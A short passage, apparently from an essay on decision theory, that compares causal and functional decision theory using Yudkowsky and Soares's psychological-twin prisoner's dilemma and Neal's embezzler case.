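However, in some cases the agent knows exactly who she is. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman and her psychological twin who sit in separate rooms and reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither woman's choice affects her twin's, so CDT recommends that both defect, and they leave with $1,000 each. Functional decision theory recommends that both cooperate. Neal recommends defecting in a similar dilemma between two embezzlers, although they are much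 less alike than the twins. His case for one-boxing depends on there being a chance that the agent's choice causes the prediction, whereas functional decision theory requires only that the same reasoning produces the choice and the prediction.
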